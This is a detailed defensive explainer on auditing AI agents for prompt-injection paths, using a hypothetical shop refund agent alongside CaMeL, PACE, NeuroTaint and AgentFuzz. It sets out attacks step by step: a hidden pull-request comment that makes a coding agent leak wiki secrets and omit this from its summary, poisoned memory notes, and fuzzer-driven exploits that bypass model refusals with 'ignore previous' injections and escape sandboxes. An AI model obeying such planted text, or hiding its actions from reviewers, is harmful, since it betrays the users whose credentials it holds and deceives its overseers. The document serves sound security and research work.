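The model may supply `order_id`, but `verified_customer_id` has to come from something the email's author can't control, such as a login. If the model extracts the customer's identity from the email, a stranger can supply both values, and the query gives no protection. Parameters don't help when the model writes the whole query, as it does on Pedro and colleagues' job site, so the database role has to set the limits there.

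A type that accepts any string restricts very little. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* describes Markdownify, a server with a tool that converts web pages to a simple text format. The tool checked only that the address wasn't empty, so it could also fetch pages meant for the server alone. A fix limited the tool to web addresses outside private networks. A user then pointed out that the new check was minimal and had inherited its weaknesses from another project.

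### Sandboxes and people

A sandbox lets the dangerous call run but limits what it can affect. When Adversa AI had SWE-agent delete everything it could inside its container, a marker file on the host was unchanged. For the support agent's `run_report`, the auditor should record that model-written code still runs. The auditor should also note that the container closes the path from that code to the rest of the shop's systems if the container holds no keys and has no network access. The sales figures inside the container remain exposed. A container around `issue_refund` would achieve little, because the tool has to reach the payment service to work.

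Sandboxes can also be turned off. OpenHands and SWE-agent both have a documented setting that runs commands directly on the host, and neither has another guard when the sandbox is off. An auditor has to check the setting on the deployed system.

Human approval is harder to assess. Chen and Lin cite Anthropic's figure that users accept 93% of Claude Code's approval requests and conclude that people approve almost anything without thinking. The figure alone doesn't prove that, since most requests may well be harmless. A better test would mix harmful requests with ordinary ones and count how many people notice the harmful ones.

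An approval step's value also depends on what the person approving can see. Plandex asks its user to approve a whole script at once, so the user can miss one harmful line among many ordinary ones. In the shop, the employee would need to see the order, the amount, the receiving account and the source of each value, not just a button labelled "Approve refund?" An approval step also closes a path only if the attacker can't change its settings. In Aider, a project's own configuration file can turn on automatic test runs and specify the command to run, so whoever wrote the project can remove the approval step.

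### Separating the plan from the data

None of the guards so far keeps track of who wrote the text behind a call, so a type check treats a manager's order number and a stranger's alike. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, makes that origin part of the decision. Suppose an employee asks the support agent to refund the item that the latest email complains about:

1. A planning model receives the employee's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the order number and item, looks up the price and issues the refund.
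2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the order number and item in the form the program expects.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it. A value computed from others inherits their records.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these records with a policy written by the developer, for instance that the amount must come from the shop's order record. If the call breaks the policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

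An instruction in the email can't add a payment or an outgoing message to the plan, because the planning model never reads the email. But some tasks require a plan that depends on the untrusted text. If a user asks an agent to follow an installation guide, the planning model can't plan the steps without reading the guide.

Fides, which Costa and colleagues also published in 2025, keeps the usual loop in which a model decides on one step at a time. It labels data by how trustworthy and confidential it is. When a tool returns untrusted text, Fides can store it in a variable and show the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have an isolated model answer a narrow question about it, such as whether the email contains a complaint. If the planning model reads the text itself, its whole context becomes untrusted, and the policy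 can then block tool calls with serious consequences. Hiding text in variables reduces the label creep that Siddiqui and colleagues describe, but only when the planning model doesn't need to read the text.

### Checking the call just before it runs

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, put the check immediately before a tool runs. They argue that reviewing a tool beforehand often can't replace this check. In their example, versions of an email tool share the same code but give the model different instructions. One tells the model to fill in a fixed template, and another tells it to copy a password into the message. A reviewer who examines only the code can't tell these versions apart, but the difference shows once the model has written the message.

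PACE freezes a call's arguments so they can't change after the check, then runs two tests. The path test uses a record of where values came from to determine whether untrusted or secret data could reach an unsafe effect through the call. If so, it proposes a way to cut the path, usually by blocking the call. The permission test lists the call's concrete effects and compares them with what the user asked for. PACE derives that permission only from the user's authenticated request, so text in an email can't widen it.

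Suppose an employee authorises a refund of up to 5 pounds on a particular order, and the customer's email leads the model to enter 50. The path test flags the call for blocking because the email influenced it, and the call also fails the permission test because 50 exceeds the limit. If the model enters 5, the path test may still flag the call for the same reason. The permission test can then allow the call despite the flag, because it stays within what the employee authorised.

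Restoring blocked calls makes PACE usable but weakens its formal guarantee. Li and colleagues proved that, under stated conditions, recorded paths from protected data to an unsafe effect can't be completed. The proof requires PACE to keep every cut it makes, but the version in their experiments can restore blocked calls, so the proof doesn't cover all the runs behind their results.

### What the protection costs

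Li and colleagues compared PACE with other defences on eight benchmarks. The table shows their results on AgentDojo, where agents carry out office-style tasks while exposed to planted text meant to redirect them. Each cell gives the attack success rate for the most successful group of attacks, followed by the share of tasks completed.

| Defence | Qwen-3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | gpt-5.6-luna |
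|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% / 62.6% | 99.8% / 75.7% | 100% / 73.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.3% / 35.1% | 28.1% / 60.0% | 36.1% / 57.0% |
| PACE | 0% / 59.7% | 5.1% / 75.3% | 8.1% / 72.1% |

CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 16 to 27 percentage points. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, it completed at most 3.75% of tasks, compared with at least 60% for PACE. On WASP, a benchmark of web tasks, attacks succeeded in 24% to 40% of cases with Fides, compared with 5% to 19% without any defence. Fides also completed no tasks with one of the three models.

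These comparisons need caution because Li and colleagues both developed PACE and ran the competing systems. A defence that makes attacks more successful was probably a poor fit for the benchmark or its setup. CaMeL's attack success rates of 28% and 36% are also surprisingly high for a design that keeps untrusted text away from the planner. CaMeL and Fides both depend on the policies someone writes for them, so the figures reflect these particular setups more than the designs.

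How much PACE reduces task completion depends on the tasks. On the full benchmarks, an agent with PACE had a completion rate at most three percentage points below that of an undefended agent. On a smaller set of AgentDyn cases, the rate fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. Li and colleagues also used a search program that adapted its attacks on 30 AgentDojo targets. The attacks succeeded on 21 targets without a defence and on none with PACE, though a sample this small is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11% against PACE.

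They also tested the parts of PACE separately on smaller sets of cases with the Qwen model. On AgentDojo, the path test alone stopped every attack, but completed tasks dropped from 76.8% to 13.6%. The permission test alone also stopped every attack, and the agent still completed 64.6% of tasks. On AgentDyn, the path test proposed a cut in 5,842 of 6,647 checked calls. Because of label creep, a rule that blocks every call with an untrusted influence would stop most of an agent's work. The permission test avoids this because it checks whether the user authorised the effect, regardless of what text the agent has read.

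### When the value has to come from outside

Any workable policy for the support agent has to let the customer's email fill `order_id`. With CaMeL, a hostile customer can't add steps to the plan but can still give someone else's order number. PACE would block that number if the employee had specified the order, but might not if the employee had asked for a refund of "the order in this email".

Origin labels can also get lost when the model rewrites text. PACE recognises a protected value if the model copies it or encodes it in one of several known ways, but not if the model paraphrases, translates or splits it up. Its proof also excludes new text that the model has composed without a recorded source. If a customer writes "fifty pounds" and the model enters 50, the number may not match anything on record. A program avoids this problem if it ignores the model's figure and reads the price from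 the order record.

For `issue_refund`, the auditor can write down who may determine each part of the payment and which code enforces it:

| Part of the payment | Who may determine it | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| The order | The customer | A query that returns only the verified customer's orders |
| The amount | The shop | Payment code that reads the price from the order record |
| The receiving account | Nobody, once the customer has paid | A payment service that refunds only the original card |
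| Whether to pay | The shop | The delivery record, or an employee where the record is unclear |

With the first three rules in place, a stranger's email can't take money from another customer's order, raise the amount or redirect the payment. The last row is harder, because a parcel may be recorded as "delivered" when a neighbour took it. If the shop accepts the customer's word in such cases, it can lose at most what that customer paid.

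## Paths that cross several tools or sessions

The refund rules protect one call, but an agent can also do harm through a series of calls that are each acceptable on their own. For example, one call brings an outsider's text into the prompt, another reads a secret, and a third puts the secret where the outsider can see it. An auditor who examines the three tools separately finds nothing wrong, because the path exists only when the tools are combined.

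### A hidden comment in Azure DevOps

Companies use Microsoft's Azure DevOps to store code, release software and handle pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone else reviews before they take effect. Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps gives AI agents tools for the same tasks. The server left public preview in October 2025, and InfoQ (2025) reported that agents could use it to work with pull requests, builds and wikis "without exposing private data externally".

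On 21 July 2026, the security company Manifold Security published a way to steal private data through this server. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, and the security vendor Secure.com, in *Invisible Ink* (2026), describe the path:

1. The attacker, who has access to one project, opens a pull request with a small change. Its description contains an HTML comment, which the website doesn't display.
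2. A reviewer asks a coding agent to look at the pull request. The agent fetches the description through the server, which returns the hidden comment along with the visible text.
3. Following the comment, the agent approves the change and starts a release pipeline in a separate payments project. It uses the reviewer's credentials, which cover projects the attacker can't open.
4. The agent opens a confidential wiki page that contains production secrets.
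5. It posts the page's contents as a comment on the attacker's pull request. The hidden text also tells it to leave all of this out of its summary, so the reviewer sees an ordinary review.

Francisco Rosales, a researcher at Manifold, confirmed that the path works with two agents, Copilot CLI and Claude Code. This does not show how often a model would follow such a comment.

This is the confused deputy again. The reviewer had permission for every one of these calls, and the attacker borrowed it.

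Microsoft had already built a guard against this kind of attack, called spotlighting, which puts markers around untrusted text so that the model can distinguish data from instructions. The server applied it to pipeline output and wiki pages, but not to pull request descriptions. Microsoft's security response centre acknowledged and triaged Manifold's report. When *Invisible Ink* appeared on 22 July, Microsoft had not released a fix, and the flaw had no CVE number, the identifier public databases use for a known vulnerability.

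Extending spotlighting to descriptions would make the attack harder but wouldn't rule it out, because the markers are only more text for the model to interpret. Credentials limited to the project under review would keep the agent out of the payments project. An administrator can also restrict the server to certain groups of tools, such as repositories or wikis, according to Defra's *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from the British environment department. A review agent without the wiki and pipeline tools can't carry out steps 3 and 4 as described, although it could still approve the attacker's change.

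Manifold's attack was a demonstration, but Microsoft (2026) reported in June that a real attacker had used the same hiding place, putting instructions in an HTML comment inside a GitHub issue. The target was a copy of a large documentation project in which an AI bot responded to every new issue and could read files and create pull requests. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test which instructions worked. In such a setup, opening an issue starts the agent without any request from a reviewer.

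### The lethal trifecta and its limits

Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent with three properties. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) lists them as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The Azure DevOps agent had all three. It could read the wiki, it received the attacker's description, and it could post comments.

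The comment never left Azure DevOps, so an auditor looking for tools that contact the outside world might have missed the third ability. "Externally" has to mean any place the attacker can read. For the support agent, that includes a reply to the customer and possibly a web address the agent fetches, since the address can carry data to whoever runs the site.

The trifecta is easy to check, but the check can flag safe systems and miss unsafe ones. Suppose the shop sells its AI features as one "assistant" that is really three separate programs. The first sorts incoming email, the second answers employees' questions about orders, and the third sends the newsletter. Together they have all three abilities, so the assistant has the trifecta. But each program starts with its own prompt and receives nothing the others have written, so no path connects them. A stranger's email reaches only the sorting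 program, which has no order data to reveal and no way to send anything.

That conclusion holds only if the programs share nothing. If the sorting program saves a summary of each email in the customer's record, and the second program reads that record, the stranger's words reach a model that can look up orders. An auditor therefore has to check shared databases, files and memory as well as prompts.

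An agent can do damage without sending anything out. Defra's guidance gives the example of a hidden instruction in a bug report that makes an agent delete a code repository. Similarly, in step 3 of the Azure DevOps attack, the agent would have started the release pipeline even if it couldn't post comments. An attack doesn't need private data either, as when a stranger's email triggers a refund.

The trifecta is a test for data theft. An agent with all three abilities should be reviewed more closely, but an agent that lacks one can still have a path to a privileged action.

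### Toxic flow analysis

Toxic flow analysis systematically looks for dangerous combinations of tools. Invariant Labs, which the security firm Snyk had just acquired, introduced it in July 2025. According to Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025), the method combines information about an agent's configuration, tools and MCP servers with data recorded while agents run in production.

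First, the analysis builds a graph in which each tool is a point, and an arrow from one tool to another means that the agent could call the second after the first. One arrow goes from reading a pull request to opening a wiki page, and another goes from opening a wiki page to posting a comment.

Each tool is then labeled by how trustworthy its content is, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out.

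| Tool | Content from outsiders | Sensitive data | Possible harm at the end of a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a pull request | Yes | Sometimes | None |
| Open a wiki page | Yes, if contributors can edit it | Yes | None |
| Post a comment | No | No | Reveals data to anyone who can read the comment |
| Run a pipeline | Sometimes, in its output | Sometimes | Releases software |

Finally, the analysis searches the graph for sequences that would violate security if the agent ran them, such as reading a pull request, opening a wiki page and posting a comment. It then scores each sequence, though Snyk Labs doesn't explain how in its announcement. An auditor scoring by hand could rank sequences by the worst effect the last step could have and by how easily an outsider can write to what the first step reads, which would put the pipeline near the top.

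Snyk Labs released an early version of toxic flow analysis in MCP-scan, a scanner that examines the agents and MCP servers installed on a user's machine. It called the approach the first comprehensive method of its kind but published no detection rates with it. In November 2025, Thoughtworks, a consultancy that rates new techniques for software teams, placed toxic flow analysis in its "Assess" category. It described the technique as still in its early stages and presented the technique's results as paths to investigate further.

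### Why most flagged sequences never occur

An agent with n tools can call them in n² ordered pairs, counting a tool followed by itself. With 20 tools, there are 400 such pairs and 8,000 sequences of three calls.

Suppose four of the agent's 20 tools read untrusted content, five others read private data and another three can send data out. There are 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 ways to choose one tool of each kind. The order of the two reads doesn't matter much, because earlier results stay in the prompt. If the agent has already read the private data when the hostile text arrives, that text can still cause the agent to send the data out. The analysis therefore has to flag both orders of each combination, which makes 120 sequences. Doubling the number of tools of every kind multiplies this by eight, to 960.

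In ordinary work, the agent may use only a few of these paths. A code review usually involves reading a pull request and some files, then posting a comment. An honest reviewer's request does not lead the agent from there to a release pipeline in another project.

An auditor should not delete a sequence from the list just because it is absent from past use, since an attacker can ask for things that users never have. The Azure DevOps attack used a sequence that a normal review never contains. A sequence can be safely removed only if something other than the model prevents the second call, such as a dispatcher that refuses it or credentials that don't cover it.

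Without limits on which tools can follow which, the graph adds little to the trifecta. In the usual agent loop, the model may call any tool after any other, so the graph has an arrow between every two tools. A toxic flow then exists whenever the agent has one tool of each kind, which is the trifecta's condition. The list shows which tools are involved, but the auditor has to supply the limits that rule out some sequences.

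A search for leaked data can use a shorter list that keeps an arrow only where the first tool's result could serve as an argument of the second. For example, the text of a wiki page can become the text of a comment, so that arrow would stay. This filter is unsafe in a search for harmful actions because it would remove the arrows into a tool that takes no text, such as one that restarts a server, even though a hostile description could still lead the agent to call that tool.

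### Second-order paths

The sequences so far take place within one run of the agent. On a *second-order path*, the program stores the model's output, and the stored text reaches the sink in a later step or session. Devika, an open-source agent that writes software, had a flaw of this kind. The stored payload reached the sink only in a second interaction.

By contrast, the `eval` flaw that Liu and colleagues found in an agent's document search could be triggered with one web request. A tester can find such a flaw by sending one prompt and watching the sink. A tester who resets the agent after every prompt will miss a flaw like Devika's, because the first interaction causes no visible harm and the second never happens.

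Suppose a customer writes to the shop that her refunds always go to a new account, and the support agent saves this as a note in her record. Nothing else happens that day. A week later, an employee asks the agent to settle all open complaints. The agent reads the note, which now looks like information from the shop's own files. The employee's request is legitimate and no hostile email is in the prompt, yet an outsider's text influences where the money goes. (The payment service's rule that refunds go only to the original card would still stop it.)

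What the later reader does with the text depends on where the agent stored it.

| What the agent writes | What reads it later | How the text gains influence |
|---|---|---|
| A note in a customer's record | The model, when someone asks about the customer | It looks like the shop's own information |
| An entry in the agent's memory | The model, in a later session | It looks like something the agent already learned |
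| A file of instructions for a project | The model, as part of its standing instructions | Data has become an instruction |
| A settings file | The program itself | The program obeys it without asking a model |

Memory has received the most attention from researchers. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four attacks on AI agents that separate teams published within about ten days in July 2026. Settings files can be worse, because a model may ignore a suspicious note in its memory, but a program applies its settings. For example, project settings in the coding agent Aider can specify a test command, so a change to one line could determine what runs in the next session. If an agent can write to a file that controls its own approvals, the auditor should treat that write as a privileged action, even if it has no effect until the next start.

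Static tracers often miss second-order paths because the program contains no direct link between saving a value and loading it. The code that saves a note and the code that reads it may be in different files and run a week apart. An auditor can find these paths by listing every place the agent stores text, who can influence that text, and which code reads it. The simplest safe rule is to give everything in a store the trust level of the store's least trusted author. If customers' emails can influence a record's notes, for example, all the notes count as untrusted.

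That rule is crude because an employee's remark loses its trusted status as soon as it shares a field with a customer's text. NeuroTaint uses a more precise method, which labels each entry with its origin and keeps the label attached.

### Reconstructing origins from a log

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a program designed to audit an agent's past actions and determine which untrusted source influenced which sink. The program reads the agent's log, including the user's prompts, the model's written reasoning, every tool call with its arguments and result, and every memory operation. A policy file lists which tools count as sources and which as sinks.

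NeuroTaint builds a graph from this log, with one node for each tool call. Labels on the connections record where content came from and how certain the link is. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels with it and restores them when the agent loads the entry, even days later. NeuroTaint waits until the agent calls a sink and then examines everything in the graph that leads to that call, so loading an entry doesn't raise an alarm by itself.

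In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast on the first day. On the fourth day, a user asks it for an operations report, and the agent includes the forecast. The log of the second session shows only a report based on a stored note. NeuroTaint can use the saved labels to connect the report to the document from the first day.

#### Copied and paraphrased text

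To find out whether source text appears in a sink's arguments, NeuroTaint tries four comparisons, from the most exact to the most general:

1. It adds a unique random token to the content that a source returns. If the token turns up in the arguments, the agent has copied from that source.
2. It looks for partial copies by finding the longest series of pieces that both texts contain in the same order. It divides that length by the length of the shorter text, and a result of 0.15 or more counts as a match.
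3. For paraphrases, it converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how similar the lists are. A score of 0.60 is enough in ordinary cases, but text from memory needs 0.85.
4. It splits long documents into chunks and compares each one, because a single hostile paragraph barely affects the overall meaning of a long web page.

For example, a web page might tell the agent to forward all email to a certain address, and the agent might later say that it is best practice to copy that address into its messages. The two statements share few words, but their meanings are close enough for the third comparison to match them. Once the agent has stored and reloaded a paraphrase, it has to be closer to the original to match, because the threshold for memory is higher.

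#### Influence without copying

If all four comparisons fail, NeuroTaint tests whether the source influenced the decision to make the call. It replaces the source's content in the record with something neutral, such as a message that the search found nothing. A language model then judges whether the agent would still have made the same call. If not, NeuroTaint reports the source as an influence.

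This covers decisions such as the yes-or-no refund, which leave no text to compare. But the answer is one model's opinion about what an agent would have done, and the confidence score is that model's own estimate. NeuroTaint can also miss a cause when two sources have the same content, because it removes sources one at a time. If two emails both ask for the refund, the agent might still pay it with either one removed. The tests could then rule out both emails, although together they caused the payment.

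#### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their benchmark of 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted content is supposed to reach or influence a sink in half of the scenarios, while in the rest the agent uses the same kinds of tools without such a flow. They ran each scenario five times, with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model, and took the majority result. They compared NeuroTaint with Fides, which labels data by trustworthiness.

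| | NeuroTaint | Fides |
|---|---|---|
| Flows found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| F1 score | 0.928 | 0.522 |

NeuroTaint's result is strong, but Fides is a weak baseline on this benchmark. A program that raised an alarm in every scenario would score 0.667, more than Fides did. Fides raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks, which looks more like a problem with the setup than a weakness of the method. On the other 16, it found 108 of 160 flows, still far fewer than NeuroTaint. Fides was also built to stop dangerous calls. For that purpose, it can be reasonable to treat any path from a source to a sink as suspect, but TaintBench counts this as an error when nothing flowed.

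The two systems performed almost identically on two older benchmarks by other researchers. Those benchmarks label unsafe actions, not flows, so they can't confirm NeuroTaint's advantage. The evidence for that advantage comes from a test that NeuroTaint's developers designed.

NeuroTaint missed 13 flows, ten of them because the agent had reworded the content, often several times, until it was no longer similar enough to the source. Two of these ten crossed sessions or agents. NeuroTaint's detection rate was lowest on Mem0, a library for agent memory, where it caught 7 of 10 flows. Most false alarms occurred when the agent wrote about the same topic as the untrusted source or used something the model already knew.

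The audit adds an average of a quarter of a second per unit of execution, so a company could run it on all its logs. It doesn't determine whether a flow is harmful, so Cai and colleagues tested language models to make that decision. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, labeled none of NeuroTaint's 16 false alarms unsafe, and the real cases it kept covered 89.5% of the 200 flows.

### Paths that a log can't contain

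NeuroTaint examines logs of the calls an agent made, so it can't find a path from a pull request to a pipeline if no attacker has yet put an instruction in a pull request. Its test can replace a source in a recorded run with neutral content, but it can't show what the agent would have done with a hostile source it never received.

The model also affects what ends up in the log. When Cai and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent instead of GPT-4.1 mini, the share of flows that NeuroTaint found fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. They attribute the drop to the stronger model stopping some attacks before they reached a sink. The benchmark labels each scenario by its design, so it counts a flow that never happened as missed, and the figures can't separate attacks the model stopped from flows NeuroTaint failed to detect. An auditor who finds few flows in a log may therefore be seeing the effect of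 the current model. Because the tools and credentials are the same as before, switching to a cheaper model could bring the flows back.

The tool graph has the opposite weakness, since it includes sequences that no agent has ever run. The auditor can use the graph and the log together to sort the list of flagged sequences. A sequence that also appears in the log as a flow from an outsider's text needs attention first. A sequence absent from the log stays on the list until the auditor finds a limit in the program that rules it out, or sends a harmless test instruction through a copy of the system to see how far it gets.

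## When a reachable path is exploitable

A harmless test instruction can show that a path works in a copy of the system, but not what an attacker could do with it in the real one. If an email makes the support agent run a line of Python that prints a number, the auditor knows that a stranger's text can determine what `run_report` executes. Stealing the sales figures this way would also depend on whether the model writes harmful code as readily as harmless code, and on what the container can connect to.

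### Five levels of evidence

An auditor can sort findings by how much someone has demonstrated. The examples below concern the path from a customer's email to `exec`, which `run_report` calls to run Python code.

| Level | What someone has shown | Example | What is still unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sensitive operation exists | A text search finds `exec` | Whether anything the model writes gets there |
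| 2 | Model output can flow to it | A tracer connects the model's answer to `exec` | Whether an outsider can influence the answer |
| 3 | An attacker can control that output | A test email changes the code that the model writes | Whether the changed code passes the checks before `exec` |
| 4 | A test triggers the sink | In a copy of the system, code requested by the email runs and prints a number | Whether harmful code would run too, and what it could reach |
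| 5 | A harmful effect occurs in the deployed configuration | With the shop's real model, settings and network rules, the code sends the sales figures to an outside address | How often the attack works, and whether it will survive the next update |

A sink counts as reachable from level 2 upward, and a path counts as exploitable at level 5. Testers don't have to go through the levels in order. Someone who sends a lucky prompt can reach level 4 without reading the code. A failed test doesn't lower a finding's level, because the tester may just have chosen the wrong words.

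Level 5 is awkward to test because a successful attack on the live shop does real harm. Testers usually work on a copy with invented customers and a payment service that moves no money. Any other difference between the copy and the live shop weakens the result. For example, if the copy's container can reach the internet and the live shop's can't, testers can find a leak that the live shop doesn't have.

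### One sink, three verdicts

AgentSecGraph, a static analyser that *Beyond Predefined Sinks* introduced in 2026, is built around the difference between the lower levels. Its main example compares three tools that end in the same operation. In simplified form, they look like this:

```python
def tool_a(command):
    run_shell(command)

def tool_b(command):
    command = "date"
    run_shell(command)

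def tool_c(command):
    if command in ALLOWED:
        run_shell(command)
```

A text search gives the same result for `tool_a`, `tool_b` and `tool_c`. In `tool_a`, the agent's argument goes straight to the shell. In `tool_b`, a fixed value replaces the argument first, so the model controls only whether the program looks up the date. In `tool_c`, the argument reaches the shell only if it is on an allowlist, so whether the path is exploitable depends on what the list permits.

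AgentSecGraph searched 67 open-source agent repositories and found 23,866 candidate operations, such as running commands, writing files and calling external tools. For 9,821 of them (41%), it recovered a dependency, meaning a possible flow from some input to the operation. For 3,075 (13%), it found a possible guard but did not test whether the guard works.

Many of the 9,821 dependencies may fall short of level 2. AgentSecGraph matched only 749 candidates to a construct from an agent framework it recognizes, such as a function registered as a tool. That leaves at least 9,072 dependencies without this evidence that a model supplies the input, and someone would still have to check where the input comes from.

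The results also vary a great deal between kinds of operation:

| Operation | Candidates | With a dependency | With a possible guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing files | 5,013 | 84% | 13% |
| Running generated code | 55 | 44% | 42% |
| Running commands | 2,722 | 34% | 12% |
| Calling external tools | 5,344 | 11% | 1% |
| Controlling a browser | 588 | 2% | 2% |

AgentSecGraph follows values locally instead of through the whole program, and its analysis of TypeScript and JavaScript is weaker than its analysis of Python. When it finds no dependency for a candidate, the input may come from too far away in the program for it to trace. These percentages therefore don't mean that browser control is safer than writing files.

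*Beyond Predefined Sinks* also reports a separate set of 22 behaviours from 13 repositories, each reproduced under controlled conditions. One is a confirmed vulnerability and another awaits disclosure. The other 20 are guarded, meaning the behaviour is real but a check, a sandbox or the tool's intended use was a reason not to call it a vulnerability under the conditions tested.

The rate of one vulnerability in 22 behaviours can't be applied to the 9,821 dependencies, because the 22 are not a random sample. A behaviour entered the set only if someone chose to examine it and managed to reproduce it, and five language models had helped decide which candidates to look at early. The set shows that a reproducible behaviour often isn't a vulnerability, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

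"Reproduced" can also refer to tests of different strength. A tester can replace the function that runs a command with a stand-in that only records its argument. This shows what the program would have run, which comes close to level 4, but the command never runs. Running the command in isolation shows its effect. A paired test of an attack and a defence shows whether the defence stops that attack.

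A sink with no guard may not be a vulnerability. One of the repositories, winremote-mcp, gives agents tools to run shell commands, start applications and control services. In a smaller study of nine cases, *Beyond Predefined Sinks* confirms that the shell tool has no guard but doesn't claim that this is a vulnerability. The tool exists to run commands, so whether the missing guard is a vulnerability depends on who can influence the agent that calls it.

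### Steering a prompt towards a sink

AgentFuzz (Liu et al., USENIX Security 2025) tries to reach level 4 automatically. It is a fuzzer, a program that tries many inputs on a running system and keeps changing the ones that get closest to a target. Ordinary fuzzers flip bits, which would turn an English request into gibberish, so AgentFuzz has a language model write and revise the prompts.

One of its targets was the document search mentioned earlier, which passes part of its input to `eval`. For such a sink, AgentFuzz works as follows:

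1. It traces the calls backward from the sink and collects the names of the functions and classes on the way. Here, the names mention a search and a permission check.
2. A language model infers from these names what the tool does and writes an ordinary request for it, such as a search for documents with a permission check.
3. AgentFuzz sends the request to the agent, records which functions run, and scores the result.
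4. It selects a request with a high score and changes it. If the agent picked the wrong tool, a language model rewords the request. If the agent picked the right tool but a condition in the code failed, a constraint solver computes a value that would satisfy the condition. AgentFuzz then finds the part of the prompt that ended up in the tool's argument and puts the value there.
5. Once the sink runs, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless piece of code, such as a command to print a number, and watches whether it arrives.

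The document search calls `eval` only if its input contains a certain keyword. A tester who sends ordinary questions would probably never include that keyword, but the solver can derive the requirement from the code.

With the settings that Liu and colleagues used, the score of a prompt is

F = 0.5·S + 0.5/x − (0.2·s + 0.1·c)

where S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions that ran match the target in meaning. The distance x is the number of steps in the program from those functions to the sink. The counts s and c record how often AgentFuzz has already selected this prompt and its chain of calls, so that it doesn't get stuck on one attempt.

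With these settings, the rating can contribute up to 5 points and the distance at most 0.5. This weighting makes sense for agents because the distance is often unknown. If the program picks its tools by name at run time, the map of the code has no link to follow, and AgentFuzz treats the distance as infinite. Without the rating, AgentFuzz found 27 flaws instead of 34. When it started from generic attack prompts instead of requests written for each tool, it found 19.

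Liu and colleagues ran AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents containing 828 sinks in total, with five minutes allowed per sink. It found 34 flaws in 14 of the agents. The language model cost at most $6.90 per agent on average, so an attacker could afford the same search. The reported average of 122 minutes per flaw is the total running time of 69 hours divided by 34, including time spent on sinks that yielded nothing.

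### From a printed number to a working attack

A prompt that makes an agent print a number may fail with code that looks malicious, because the model may refuse. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the harmless code with harmful code in all 34 cases, and every attack worked.

In 14 cases, they first had to get past the model's refusal or the developer's instructions in the prompt. They did so with simple injection texts from the earlier work on LLMSmith, such as telling the model to ignore what it had read before. In five cases, the code had to escape a sandbox. The two groups may overlap, so between 15 and 20 of the flaws needed neither step.

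Every agent in the test used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the figure of 14 is weak evidence of how often current models refuse. The attackers were users who typed their prompts directly into the agent's web service. The results reach level 5 for an agent with the same model, installed in the same way, but they don't show that a stranger could carry out the same attacks through an email or a web page.

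The review of 83 unflagged sinks, mentioned earlier, also gives an idea of what AgentFuzz had missed:

| Result of the review | Sinks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt could control the input | 78 | 94% |
| A strict check blocked harmful values | 4 | 5% |
| A real flaw that AgentFuzz had missed | 1 | 1% |

The missed flaw was the one in Devika, which needs a second interaction.

The sample of 83 unflagged sinks contained one missed flaw and represents about 794 such sinks. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed roughly ten flaws, though a sample this small is compatible with anything from one to about fifty. Liu and colleagues report that AgentFuzz found 34 of 35 known flaws, or 97%. If it missed ten, it found about 77%. A developer whose agent passes such a test has good reason to worry less about most of its sinks, but can't conclude that all of them are safe.

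### "The model refuses, so the path is only theoretical"

Suppose the auditor reports that a customer's email can influence the code in `run_report`. The developer tries a few hostile emails, the model declines each time, and the developer closes the report as theoretical. For that conclusion to hold, all of the following have to be true:

- The harmful action can't happen unless the model cooperates.
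- The model can tell that the request is harmful.
- It refuses in every wording an attacker might find.
- The shop keeps the same model and settings.
- The attacker gets only a few attempts.

There is evidence that models refuse more than they used to. Xu and colleagues reviewed all the closed prompt-injection flaws in the repository of OpenClaw, a personal assistant, and tried to reproduce each one with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only six still worked. They attribute the failure of the rest to the models' safety training, which would mean that a change in the models, rather than a repair to the code, stopped the same texts from working.

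That supports treating refusal as a useful obstacle. But the six include a flaw that let a command past OpenClaw's allowlist, so refusal had not dealt with every serious case. An old attack can also fail for a trivial reason, such as imitating a format that the newer model doesn't recognise. Failing to reproduce an attack shows only that its text doesn't work on these two models, both from 2025, and different text might still work.

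Some exploits work without the model's cooperation. Two by Santra and colleagues take effect at startup, so no amount of safety training would stop them.

When the model does take part, the text may contain nothing suspicious for it to refuse, as with a false report of a lost parcel or an install command in a fake guide. Whether acting on the text causes harm then depends on facts outside it.

The developer's few hostile emails are also a poor sample of what an attacker could write. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), a study from the German research centre CISPA, tested 37 real applications with 185 injected tasks and 21 kinds of attack instruction. It found them more vulnerable than the applications researchers usually build for such tests, and simple attack instructions worked better than complex ones. Defences in the prompt and in the model both had clear limits.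 An attacker may therefore need less skill than the research literature suggests, and a low success rate on a laboratory benchmark may not hold for a real product.

The study made 143,745 queries, exactly 37 × 185 × 21, so it seems to have tested each combination only once. A real attacker could repeat the promising ones.

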